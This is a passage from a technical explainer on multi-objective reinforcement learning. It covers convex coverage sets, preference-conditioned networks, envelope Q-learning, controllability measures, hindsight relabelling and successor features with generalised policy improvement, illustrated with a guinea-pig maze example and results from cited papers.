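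Sometimes the weights change partway through a task, when the agent can no longer follow the policy that would have been best from the start. If an animal has turned left to find hay for Chester and its tastes become Louis's, its best remaining choice is location 4, although no agent with fixed weights would set out for it. Convex hull value iteration handles this because it stores a set of value vectors for every state. Hayes and colleagues point to a similar difficulty in military purchasing, where switching plans can bring large financial penalties and leave the forces temporarily unbalanced. To choose well, the planner would need to include existing orders in the state and the cost of cancelling them in the rewards.

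The agent may also be able to work out the new weights itself. Mehta and colleagues note that this is easy if it receives the scalar reward along with the vector, because the scalar is a weighted sum of the vector's components. If a meal of [0.7, 0.4] gives a satisfaction of 0.55 and the weights add to 1, both weights must be 0.5. Barrett and Narayanan suggest watching someone who already acts well under the new weights. A guinea pig that runs to location 3 must have a hay weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and further choices in other mazes would narrow the range.

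### The cost of covering every weighting

All this preparation can be expensive. If each set holds n vectors and there are d objectives, Barrett and Narayanan estimate that their algorithm multiplies the cost of ordinary reinforcement learning by

O(n^(2⌊d/2⌋))

Scaling and translation take little computation because they process each vector only once. Summing takes much more, because two sets of n vectors have n² possible sums, and finding the hull of that many points takes time proportional to (n²)^⌊d/2⌋. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so the exponent of n is d when d is even and d − 1 when it is odd. Faster methods exist for two or three objectives.

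Barrett and Narayanan expect the extra computation to be manageable with five objectives or fewer, but that depends on n, the number of vectors. With five objectives the factor is n⁴, which is about 1,300 for six vectors and 100 million for a hundred. Some real decisions involve many more objectives. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of tank purchasing that considers seventeen. Even with only six vectors, the factor would be 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion. These figures ignore constant factors and describe a simple version of the algorithm, so they show how fast the computation grows rather than how long a particular program would take.

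Two shortcuts reduce the computation. First, if the designer knows that a weight cannot be negative, the algorithm can skip part of the hull, which halves the computation on average. Doing this for all d weights divides it by 2^d, although with seventeen objectives a factor of more than 20 million remains. Second, the vectors change little once the values have nearly settled, so the algorithm can store a reason for keeping or discarding each vector, check on the next sweep whether the reasons still hold, and rebuild the hull only if one doesn't. This check takes at most O(n²) time.

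No shortcut helps much if n is enormous. In the worst case, every policy is best for some weighting, and an environment with four actions and ten states has 4¹⁰ policies, or slightly more than a million. The known examples need far fewer, with three policies in the maze, six on the resource grid and seven regions of weights in a simulated mining task that Abels and colleagues designed. But these are all test problems, so they give little idea of how many policies a large practical task would need.

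### Choosing which weights to train on

Optimistic linear support builds a convex coverage set without calculating a hull for every state and action. The designer picks a weight vector, trains an ordinary single-objective agent on it, records the resulting value vector, and uses the results so far to pick the next weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) describes it as a state-of-the-art way to construct such a set.

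In the maze, training for Chester gives the vector [1, 0] and training for Milo gives [0, 1]. With these two policies, an animal with hay weight h can get a value of h or 1 − h, whichever is larger. The two are equal at h = 0.5, which is called a corner weight because the best known policy changes there. The known policies also do worst at this weight, with a value of 0.5.

The "optimistic" part is an estimate of how much better an undiscovered policy could be. Chester's result shows that no policy yields more than 1 unit of hay, and Milo's shows the same for carrot. A policy worth [1, 1] would be consistent with both results. At the corner weight, [0.5, 0.5], it would score 1, which is 0.5 more than the best policy found so far. The next training run therefore uses those weights, and it finds location 3, with a value of 0.6.

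There are now two corner weights, h = 0.4 and h = 0.6, and the best known policies are worth 0.6 at both. Louis's result rules out any policy worth more than 0.6 under equal weights. At h = 0.6, the best vector still possible is therefore [1, 0.2], worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The possible gain is at most 0.08 at this corner and, by symmetry, at the other. A designer willing to lose up to 0.08 can stop the search here. Otherwise, two more training runs show that nothing beats 0.6 at either corner, so the set is complete.

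Checking the corners is enough because the best attainable value between any two weights cannot rise above the straight line joining the best values at those weights. Each policy's value is a straight line when plotted against h, and the best value at each h is the highest of these lines, so the resulting curve can only bend upwards. In the maze, the best value is 0.6 at both h = 0.4 and h = 0.6, so it cannot exceed 0.6 anywhere between them, and location 3 already achieves that. With more than two objectives, the same search uses flat surfaces instead of lines, and a linear program finds the most favourable vector at each corner.

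The search took five training runs and never trained a policy to visit location 4. In a harder problem each run could take days, though the designer can save time by starting each run from the closest stored policy, much as Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent does. The guarantee depends on each run finding the best policy for its weights. If training for Louis had got stuck at location 1, the estimate of what remained possible would have been too low, and the search might have stopped early.

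Training a policy for every weighting in advance isn't always worthwhile. Abels and colleagues consider an agent that has to perform well while it learns. They measure its cumulative regret, the total gap between what it obtains and what the best policy would have obtained. Time spent training for weights not in use adds to this regret, and the weights may change before the agent has built the whole set of policies. They therefore favour learning and remembering policies as the weights change, as Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent does. That agent uses tables, which need a separate entry for every state. This is impossible when the input is a camera image, so Abels and colleagues instead use a neural network that takes the weights as an extra input.

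## Can one neural network serve every weighting of the objectives?

Correcting one entry in a table of action values leaves the others unchanged. A neural network calculates all its values from shared parameters, and every training step adjusts many of them. What it learns for Louis can therefore improve its estimates for an animal with similar tastes, but it can also worsen them for an animal with very different tastes. Abels and colleagues designed their conditioned network to keep the improvements while limiting the harm to other estimates.

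### How a conditioned network learns

The network receives the state s and the weights **w**, and outputs a value vector **Q**(s, a; **w**) for each action a. To act, the agent takes the dot product of each vector with **w** and picks the action with the highest result.

The network needs **w** as an input, even though it outputs a separate value for each objective, because the weights affect what the agent will do later. In the maze with a fork, turning right leads to [0.6, 0.6] if the agent then chooses for Louis, but to [0, 1] if it chooses for Milo. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for feeding the weights to a more recent network that predicts unweighted returns.

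Training uses stored steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward vector **r** and a next state s′. For a given weight vector, the target for the network's output is

**y**(**w**) = **r** + γ **Q**⁻(s′, a*; **w**)

Here a* is the action in s′ that looks best under **w**. **Q**⁻ is an older copy of the network, which stops the target from shifting after every update. The loss averages the error for two weight vectors, the present **w** and a **w**ⱼ that the agent picks at random from those it has met before:

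loss = ½ ( |**y**(**w**) − **Q**(s, a; **w**)| + |**y**(**w**ⱼ) − **Q**(s, a; **w**ⱼ)| )

Suppose the agent used to serve Chester and now serves Milo, and its replay buffer contains a left turn at the fork. Under Milo's weights, the next stop would be location 4, so with γ = 0.9 the target is [0.63, 0.36]. Under Chester's weights, it would be location 1, so the target is [0.9, 0]. The same stored step therefore trains the network for both animals. The loss term for the present weights helps the agent adapt quickly, while the term for earlier weights helps it retain what it learned for them.

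### Keeping varied experience

Unlike the stored rewards in Luo's Catch experiment, stored reward vectors don't go out of date when the weights change. But after a long period of serving Chester, the buffer will be full of trips to location 1, which are almost no use for learning what to do for Milo. A bigger buffer only partly helps, because by the time the agent needs the useful early trips, they may be vastly outnumbered.

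Diverse experience replay reserves half of the buffer for a varied set of runs. New runs enter the other half, which removes its oldest run when it is full. The agent then considers the removed run for the diverse half. If there isn't enough space, the agent compares the return vectors of that run and the stored runs, and discards the run whose vector is closest to its neighbours. For example, if the diverse half has room for three runs and contains two visits to location 1 and one to location 2, the agent will drop one of the visits to location 1 to make room for a visit to location 3.

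The method keeps or drops whole runs, because the network learns little about the first step from a reward at the end of a run if the steps in between are missing.

### The Minecart experiment

Abels and colleagues tested the network on Minecart, their simulated mining task. The agent sees only images. It drives a cart from a base to one of five mines, digs for two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. It can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right, mine or do nothing. The reward vector contains the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, so the weights work like the current prices of ore and fuel.

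One of the five mines yields only the first ore, another yields only the second, and the other three yield both. A mixed load wastes space in the cart when one ore is much more valuable than the other. Depending on the weights, the best policy is to stay at the base, drive quickly to one of three mines, or drive there slowly to save fuel.

The researchers changed the weights in two ways. In the "sparse" test, they drew new weights at random every 50,000 steps. In the "regular" test, the weights moved in a straight line to a random target over 10 episodes, then towards another. The table shows the mean regret per episode over 10 runs, so lower is better. For scale, a full cart of a single ore is worth 1.5, before discounting, to a user who cares only about that ore.

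| Agent | Sparse, standard replay | Sparse, diverse replay | Regular, standard replay | Regular, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on current weights | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Store of separate networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Conditioned network, current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
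| Conditioned network, random earlier weights only (CN-UVFA) | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |
| Network with scalar outputs (UVFA) | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.435 | 0.430 |

The baseline, the single network in the first row, predicts value vectors but doesn't receive the weights as an input, so it has to relearn after each sparse change. The conditioned network's regret was 22% lower with standard replay and 44% lower with diverse replay.

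The store of separate networks is a neural version of Natarajan and Tadepalli's policy store. With sparse weight changes and diverse replay, it eventually did as well as the conditioned network. Their regrets over the last 250,000 steps were 0.063 and 0.068, not a significant difference. But when the weights changed continually, the store did much worse than the baseline, which settled on one policy for all weights. None of the store's networks had time to learn accurate values, so it kept overrated old policies and discarded better new ones.

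Both terms of the loss helped in the sparse test. Without the term for earlier weights, the conditioned network did worse than the baseline unless it had diverse replay. Removing the term for the current weights made the network slow to learn what the new user wanted. In the regular test, leaving out the term for earlier weights did little harm, probably because the weights changed too often for the network to specialise in any of them.

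Diverse replay also made little difference to the conditioned network in the regular test, because constant change already kept the ordinary buffer varied. In the sparse test, the choice of which experiences to keep mattered a lot. A rule that favours the most exploratory actions raised the network's regret from 0.253 to 0.414.

An agent that receives a vector can still do badly. The researchers also tried learning the best possible value for each objective separately and then applying the weights. In the sparse test with standard replay, this agent's regret was 0.732, more than twice the baseline's. The maze with a fork shows why. The left passage offers up to 1 unit of hay and up to 0.4 of carrot, but no single stash there offers both amounts. The agent would value the left passage at 0.7 for Louis, although the best meal there is worth only 0.55 to him.

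### Does it help to predict the objectives separately?

The conditioned network differs from the baseline in several ways, so its success doesn't show how much the vector output contributes. The last two rows of the table are a closer test. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a network that takes a goal as an extra input. Abels and colleagues used the weights as the goal and had the network output one number per action. CN-UVFA had the same overall architecture and chose training weights the same way, but it output vectors.

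With standard replay, the network with vector outputs had 15% less regret in the sparse test (0.288 against 0.338) and 36% less in the regular test (0.278 against 0.435). It also had less regret in Deep Sea Treasure, a simpler game in which a submarine can travel longer to reach a more valuable treasure. The figures there were 0.025 against 0.034 with sparse changes and 0.029 against 0.057 with regular ones. The paper's tables give no error bars, but the network with vector outputs had less regret in all four comparisons.

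However, the UVFA also had access to the reward vector. To train it on earlier weights, the program multiplied each stored vector by those weights. This would have been impossible if the agent had received only one number per step. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of predicting the objectives separately when both agents receive a reward vector, not the benefit of receiving the vector, which is the subject of the original claim.

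### How quickly did it adapt?

Vamplew and colleagues cite this paper as one of two sources for their statement that a multi-objective agent can adapt "almost immediately". The regular test supports this claim best. Over the last 250,000 steps, the conditioned network's regret was 0.069 with standard replay, compared with 0.258 for the baseline. The weights kept changing, so the agent couldn't have learned a new policy from scratch for each setting and must have used what it had learned from other weights.

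The sparse test is less clear. Each average covers all 50,000 steps after a change, so it doesn't show how well the agent did in the first few episodes. With standard replay, the conditioned network still had a regret of 0.184 over the last 250,000 steps, about two thirds of the baseline's 0.275. The agent had the reward vector, the new weights and a network designed to use them, but its replay buffer lacked the experience it needed.

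The network also continued to train throughout both tests. The results fit a narrower claim, that an agent adapts quickly after long training on varied objective weights and experience. A cleaner test would be to train the network, freeze it, and then give it new objective weights.

### Borrowing from other weights

A different network from the same year comes closer to that test. When the conditioned network calculates a target for Louis, it uses only the estimates it has made for Louis. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, proposed envelope Q-learning, which lets the target borrow from estimates for other weights:

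**y**(**w**) = **r** + γ **Q**(s′, a*; **w***)

Here a* and **w*** are the action and weight vector that together maximize **w** · **Q**(s′, a′; **w**′). The search covers other weight vectors **w**′, but it always uses **w** to weight the objectives.

Suppose the network is calculating a target for the step that leads to the fork. Its estimates for Louis are still poor, at [1, 0] for turning left and [0, 1] for turning right, each worth 0.5 to him. For Chester, it has learned that turning right leads to location 3, which yields [0.6, 0.6]. Chester would rather turn left, but an off-policy method can still learn what he would do after turning right. An ordinary update for Louis would use a vector worth 0.5, but the envelope update finds and uses Chester's vector, which is worth 0.6 to Louis.

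This resembles Barrett and Narayanan's method, which also compares policies that suit different weights, but the network doesn't need to store a set of vectors for every state. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to the best utility for every weight vector. In practice, the program searches only a random sample of weights and the network only approximates the values, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will achieve this.

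The loss also changes during training. At first it measures the error in the whole vector, which keeps the predictions close to returns the agent can obtain. It then shifts gradually towards the error in utility, because the vector error is hard to minimise when there are many separate best policies.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with a version of the conditioned network that used the ordinary update. In one test, the agent moved through a fruit tree by choosing left or right at each branch until it reached one of 64 leaves. Each leaf offered a different mixture of six nutrients and was the best choice for some weighting of them. Another test was a restaurant booking system that had to balance successful bookings against short conversations. A third was a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, including progress, coins and staying alive. The results are averages over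 five runs.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | Coverage of the best policies (1 is perfect) | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit tree | Average shortfall from the best utility | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Restaurant booking | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The shortfall of 0.6% is better evidence that the agent can adapt "almost immediately" than the Minecart results are, because after the learning phase the agent needed only the new weight vector as an input. Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 leaves, so performance still depends on how many policies a network has to represent. In Deep Sea Treasure, the ordinary update was close to perfect, and the difference between the two methods wasn't significant.

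The researchers also tested the agent without telling it the new weights. They kept the trained network fixed, gave the agent only a scalar reward for the new task, and searched for the weights that brought the highest return. In the fruit tree, after 15 episodes of a task that rewarded only protein, the method put 96% of the weight on protein. When the task rewarded only vitamins or only minerals, it put 75% on the right nutrient.

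Super Mario was harder. After 100 episodes, the method gave the largest weight to the right objective in three of five tasks. When the hidden goal was eliminating enemies, it gave coins a weight of 0.39 and enemies only 0.23.

Later systems often use one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. *PCHC* (2026) uses this approach to let a humanoid robot change its behaviour as its user's preferences change. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) also trains an action network that takes the weights as an input, with a critic that outputs a vector. To update the action network, it replaces the weights with the gradient of the utility function, which measures how much utility a small increase in each objective would add. When the utility function is a weighted sum, this gradient is **w**.

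### Do the networks obey their weights?

A network can take a weight vector as input and still behave the same way whatever the weights are. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that several standard measures of multi-objective performance may not reveal this. One of the most common is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's results match or beat, measured from a poor reference point.

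With [−0.1, −0.1] as the reference point, an agent in the guinea pigs' maze that chooses between locations 1, 2 and 3 according to the weights has a hypervolume of 0.57. An agent that always goes to location 3 has a hypervolume of 0.49, or 86% as much, even though it ignores the weights. Chester would get 0.6 from the second agent, compared with 1 from the first.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changing the weights changes behaviour in the intended way. For each objective, they measure the rank correlation between its weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always goes with a higher return, 0 means no consistent relationship, and a negative number means that the return tends to fall as the weight rises. Even a perfect agent could score below 1 when there are three or more objectives, because its return on one also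 depends on how the remaining weight is divided among the others.

The researchers trained a version of PPO that took the objectives' weights as input and had a critic with one output per objective. They also trained two kinds of agent that ignored the weights. For each method and game, they trained 30 agents with different random seeds and selected the best runs. They tested the agent that took weights as input on 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

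| Game | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Team battle game | Experience 0.74, deaths 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | Deaths 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |

The agent followed its weights well in Tetris, but only partly in the other two games. In Snake, a higher weight on eating the remains of other snakes was associated with a lower return from eating them. All the correlations except those for towers and food were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the problem could lie in the reward design, the training or the game itself. Since they selected the best runs, the results don't show how often training produces an agent that follows its weights.

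In two of the three games, ordinary PPO, which ignored the weights, had a higher hypervolume than the agent that took them as input. In the team battle game, PPO scored 1.33 and the other agent scored 0.37. This is partly because PPO often played better than the agent that had to serve many preferences. But PPO couldn't respond to a change in preferences at all, which a researcher couldn't tell from the hypervolumes alone.

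In the same paper, the researchers changed the reward halfway through a 1,000-step game of Tetris, switching the weights from combos and fast drops to rotation alone. After a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory of recent steps, the agent began rotating pieces much more often, without any retraining. This is one game, and rotation is the easiest objective to see, so the result shows that rapid adaptation is possible but not how reliable it is.

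### One critic or several?

In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) again compare scalar and vector values, this time using a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk in a given direction while following weights for five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. Some agents had a single critic that learned from the weighted sum of the rewards. Others had a separate critic for each objective and combined the critics' estimates just before updating the policy. All the agents received the weights as input.

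The researchers trained each kind of agent three times, for 1.2 billion steps, in each of two simulation systems. They then raised one style weight at a time and measured how strongly that style responded and how much the other four changed.

| Measure | ProtoMotions, one critic | ProtoMotions, separate critics | MimicKit, one critic | MimicKit, separate critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.298 |
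| Response of the chosen style | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.510 | 0.485 |
| Disturbance of the other styles | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.402 | 0.350 |
| Reward for the walking task | 0.761 | 0.409 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

In ProtoMotions, the single critic produced a much wider range of behaviour and better walking than the separate critics, but changing one style disturbed the others more. In MimicKit, the separate critics had the higher hypervolume, and changing one style again disturbed the others less. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure, and their experiments don't show why the methods rank differently in the two systems.

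These results weaken the claim that separate predictions are always better. They also come closer to testing a scalar reward than the UVFA comparison does. PPO learns from fresh experience, so the agent with one critic never had to rescore old steps under other weights. It could have trained the same way with only the weighted reward and the current weights, which matters for the argument that a scalar-reward agent can adapt if the weights are part of its state.

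Predicting each reward term separately also did not consistently improve ordinary task performance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) compared standard PPO with a version whose critic had a separate output for each reward term. The separate outputs improved performance by an average of 2.1% on 13 standard robot tasks, but reduced it by 12% on two tasks that the researchers designed to have several objectives.

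### Losing part of the range

A conditioned network can also lose the ability to serve some weights because of how it reuses experience. Hindsight relabelling was originally designed for agents with goals. If a robot tries to reach one spot and ends up at another, the program relabels the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot. Some multi-objective methods do something similar with weights, replacing the trade-off the agent was asked to make with the one it achieved.

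The analogy is weaker than it looks. A robot that reaches a spot has shown how to get there, but if a robot asked to balance speed against energy use shuffles briefly and falls over, it hasn't shown the best behaviour for any balance of the two. In the maze, if most early runs ended at location 1, relabelling would turn most requests into requests for hay, and the network would get little practice at serving Milo.

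*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. Most of the 36 combinations had 16 runs with relabelling and 16 without, each lasting 150,000 steps. Relabelling clearly reduced performance in 19 combinations, improved it in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16. In the worst case, on a task with a simulated running cheetah, average performance fell by about four standard deviations.

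Part of the damage in earlier versions came from an error in the usual formula, which sets negative amounts to zero before turning the achieved rewards into weights. Costs such as energy use are always negative, so the relabelled weights could never favour saving energy. Bonin and colleagues corrected this before running their main comparison. The correction removed the harm in one task with a four-legged robot, but not in most of the others.

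They call the remaining problem preference coverage collapse. To measure it, they counted a weight vector as abandoned if the agent's utility for it fell below 90% of the utility achieved without relabelling. In the combinations that relabelling harmed, the agents abandoned an average of 69% of the possible weight vectors. This measure uses the same results as the performance scores, so it describes the harm but doesn't independently explain it.

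In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, relabelling half the steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them reduced performance by about 3.5 standard deviations. The network had learned to predict the trade-offs that came up often in training but had too little training on the rest. Noisy labels don't seem to be responsible, because the network's prediction errors were smaller with the relabelled weights in 34 of the 36 combinations.

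The repair was to mix the two sets of weights:

**w** used in training = 0.75 × **w** requested + 0.25 × **w** achieved

This change reduced the share of abandoned weight vectors from 69% to 6%. It restored performance in 16 of the 19 combinations that relabelling had harmed and preserved the improvement in the one it had helped, but worsened one previously unaffected combination. The tasks had only two or three objectives, so these results don't show whether the same mixture would protect a network covering many more.

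## How can stored values be recombined for a new task?

When the weights change, Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent picks one stored policy for the whole task and must then improve it through further learning. An agent that stores values for every action can instead choose among its policies at each step, which sometimes produces better behaviour than following any one of them alone. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed this approach in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for agents that receive a scalar reward but can also observe, or learn, the features the reward depends on.

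### Separating features from weights

Suppose a list of features **φ** describes each step and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = **φ** · **w**. In the guinea pigs' maze, the features are the amounts of hay and carrot in a meal and the weights are the animal's tastes. The same **w** multiplies every term of the return, so it can move outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[ **φ**₁ · **w** + γ**φ**₂ · **w** + … ] = E[ **φ**₁ + γ**φ**₂ + … ] · **w** = **ψ**(s, a) · **w**

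The vector **ψ** holds the policy's successor features. Each entry is the amount of one feature that the agent can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted. The agent can learn **ψ** with the usual methods for action values, using the features in place of the reward. When the reward weights **w** change, the agent can multiply the stored **ψ** by the new weights to get the old policy's value under the new reward, without new experience.

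This is the same algebra as for a vector action value. Alegre and colleagues show that if each objective's reward is defined as one of the features, the definitions of successor features and vector action values match term by term, so an algorithm that learns one can learn the other. A multi-objective agent receives the vector as its reward, whereas an agent that uses successor features needs only a scalar reward from the environment, because the features can come from its other observations or from learning.

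An agent that has both the features and the scalar reward can work out the new weights, as Mehta and colleagues' agent could from a reward vector and a scalar. With many features and noisy rewards, finding the weights becomes an ordinary regression, which is usually much easier than learning a policy. Barreto and colleagues add that a growing error in the predicted reward can reveal that the task has changed. But an agent that only visits location 3 would miss the change.

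### Choosing again at every step

Generalised policy improvement, or GPI, is the rule for combining the stored policies. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value:

action = argmax over a of ( max over i of **ψ**ᵢ(s, a) · **w** )

Suppose an animal visits two rooms in turn and eats one thing in each, with no discounting. Room 1 offers hay worth 1 or carrot worth 0.5, and room 2 offers hay worth 0.5 or carrot worth 1. The animal has stored two policies: one always takes hay, for a [hay, carrot] total of [1.5, 0], and the other always takes carrot, for a total of [0, 1.5]. Louis, who likes both equally, would get 0.75 from either policy.

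The table shows the agent's options in room 1. Each successor feature vector covers the first action and the actions the stored policy would take afterwards.

| Action in room 1 | Then follow the hay policy | Then follow the carrot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Take hay | [1.5, 0], worth 0.75 | [1, 1], worth 1 |
| Take carrot | [0.5, 0.5], worth 0.5 | [0, 1.5], worth 0.75 |

The highest value is 1, so the agent takes hay. In room 2, hay is worth 0.25 to Louis and carrot is worth 0.5, so the agent takes carrot. It earns a total of 1 from a sequence that neither stored policy contains. It can do this only if it has learned what would happen after actions that the stored policies don't take, which requires off-policy learning.

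In this example, the choice in room 1 doesn't affect what is available in room 2, so either stored policy would have been enough on its own once the agent had the new weights. Having several policies matters more when an early choice rules out later ones, as in the maze with a fork. If the agent has stored only Milo's policy, turning left looks best for Louis, because it leads to location 4, worth 0.55. Chester's policy leads from the right passage to location 3, worth 0.6. With both policies stored, the agent turns right and finds Louis's best meal, even though neither policy reaches it from the start, since Chester's begins by turning left and Milo's ends at location 2.

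### The guarantee and its limits

If the stored values are exact, GPI never does worse than the best stored policy. Taking the GPI action once, and then following whichever policy made it look best, is worth at least as much as following any one stored policy from the start. In the next state the agent chooses again, so it either keeps to that plan or replaces it with one that looks at least as good. Repeating the argument for every later step proves the result. When the values contain errors of up to ε, the theorem becomes

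Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

The maximum is over the stored policies, with all values calculated under the new reward. The penalty grows as γ approaches 1 because a small error can affect the choice at every step, and a larger γ gives later steps more weight.

This doesn't show how close the agent comes to the best possible behaviour, since all the stored policies might be poor. A second theorem limits that loss when the agent has stored the best policies for weights **w**₁, **w**₂ and so on:

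Q*(s, a) − Q_GPI(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × ( φ_max × min ‖**w** − **w**ⱼ‖ + ε )

Q* is the best attainable value. The term min ‖**w** − **w**ⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The reward for any one step can differ between the two tasks by at most the product of these terms. The ε again covers errors in the stored values and in the estimated weights. The factor in front adds up the possible losses over time and includes a 2 because the agent may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it uses.

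The bound implies that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has already solved, but the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.9, its leading factor is 20. If the agent has policies for Chester and Milo and now serves Louis, the nearest stored weights are about 0.71 from Louis's, and φ_max is 1. The bound therefore allows a loss of 14, although no meal in the maze is worth more than 0.6 to Louis. It guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the nearest stored weights are within 0.005 of the new ones. Covering every mixture of hay and carrot that closely would take about 140 policies, although three are enough to serve every animal perfectly.

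### Early transfer experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding 12 objects of three kinds on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each kind of object. Across 250 such tasks, the agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice as much on average as one that used an earlier method of reusing policies. The agent using the earlier method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. These averages cover 30 runs. All the agents received a signal when the task changed, and Q-learning then started from scratch because this worked significantly better than keeping its old values.

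To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers switched off GPI but kept the successor features. The agent still started ahead of the earlier reuse method, but the two eventually performed equally well. Most of the lasting gain therefore seems to come from combining policies. The method's performance fell only gradually as the researchers added irrelevant features or made the features noisier.

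In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on only four of them, but its performance on the other eight also improved. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so it was learning predictions about the other eight throughout training. It also received the weights for each task directly. The experiment shows that an agent can combine old policies to reach new targets when its designers have already chosen features that cover those targets.

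### Where the features come from

The proof that an agent trained for Chester cannot always choose well for Louis depends on the two mazes looking the same, so it fails if the agent can see the carrot. Even then, an agent that learns features by predicting Chester's reward may not learn to represent carrot, because doing so doesn't improve the prediction. It could use that reward as its only feature, which would satisfy r = **φ** · **w** exactly but provide no information about Milo. To learn useful features, the agent needs experience of several rewards or some other source of training.

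In the four rooms, Barreto and colleagues trained a network on data that an ordinary Q-learning agent had collected during the first 20 tasks. The network learned to predict the rewards in all 20 tasks from one shared set of features, with separate weights for each task. Agents with these learned features reached good performance sooner than an agent with perfect hand-made features. The researchers suggest this is because the learned features were active in most states, which gave the agents more to learn from. But this was an easy test of feature learning, because the network's inputs included an object detector from which it could have calculated the hand-made features exactly.

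Learning the features and the successor features at the same time is harder. The successor features are predictions of the features, so their targets move whenever the features change. The successor features also determine how the agent behaves, and therefore what data it learns the features from. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, found that this circular process could be unstable, so they used the rewards from earlier tasks as the features instead.

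In the maze, the two features could be Chester's and Louis's satisfaction. Milo's satisfaction is then twice Louis's minus Chester's. The successor features become ordinary action values, because they record what a given policy would earn for Chester and for Louis. The agent can learn them while receiving one scalar reward at a time, as long as it knows which task each reward belongs to. This is the clearest exception to the claim that a scalar-reward agent has no basis for adapting, although the agent must first be trained on several different rewards.

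The researchers tested this in a three-dimensional room full of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw only as images from its own viewpoint. After training on a few base tasks, the agent received new combinations of rewards for the four kinds of object. It performed well almost immediately, since it only had to estimate the new weights. It also did well when some objects carried negative rewards, although all the rewards in its base tasks had been positive. Agents that had to learn new action values were slower, but in some tasks they eventually matched or outperformed it. A version that started with GPI and then learned a specialised policy did best in almost all the tasks. The preparation required extensive training, because the environment took hundreds of millions of steps to solve.

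The 2018 paper also extends the bound to rewards that aren't a weighted sum of the features, by adding a term for the largest part of any single step's reward that the features can't express. If people begin to care about pesticide and the features describe only hay and carrot, the possible loss grows with the importance of pesticide. In one test, the base tasks always gave two of the object types the same reward, and the agent then faced tasks where those rewards differed. Performance fell in some cases, but usually not by much.

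### Which policies to store

Even if an agent's features can express every reward, its stored policies may not be useful for a new task. Barreto and colleagues point out that if all the base tasks had negative rewards for touching objects, standing still would be an optimal policy for each of them. The agent could still calculate the reward for any new task, but stored policies that all stand still would help little if the new task rewarded touching objects.

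In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) look for a small set of policies that is enough for any choice of feature weights. They train one policy for each feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. They prove that, with n features, GPI over these n policies earns the highest possible total reward for every choice of weights. The proof requires deterministic dynamics and features that the agent can collect independently, which the mixed meals in the maze would not allow. It also ignores discounting, so collecting an object in a thousand steps counts the same as collecting it in ten.

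Alegre and colleagues prove that if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, GPI is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, with no further learning. Such a set contains a best policy for any weights, and GPI does at least as well as every policy in the set. The set doesn't need a separate policy for each of the infinitely many weight vectors, because one policy can be best for a whole range of weights. Alver and Precup inferred from the earlier bound that guaranteeing the best discounted behaviour would take a policy for every weight vector, so they settled for total reward.

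GPI helps most while the set of policies is incomplete, because with a complete set the agent could just pick the best single policy. Alegre and colleagues use optimistic linear support to choose which policies to train, and they learn successor features for each one. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine game, the convex coverage set contains ten policies. The agent behaved optimally for every weighting after three training runs with GPI, compared with 13 without it.

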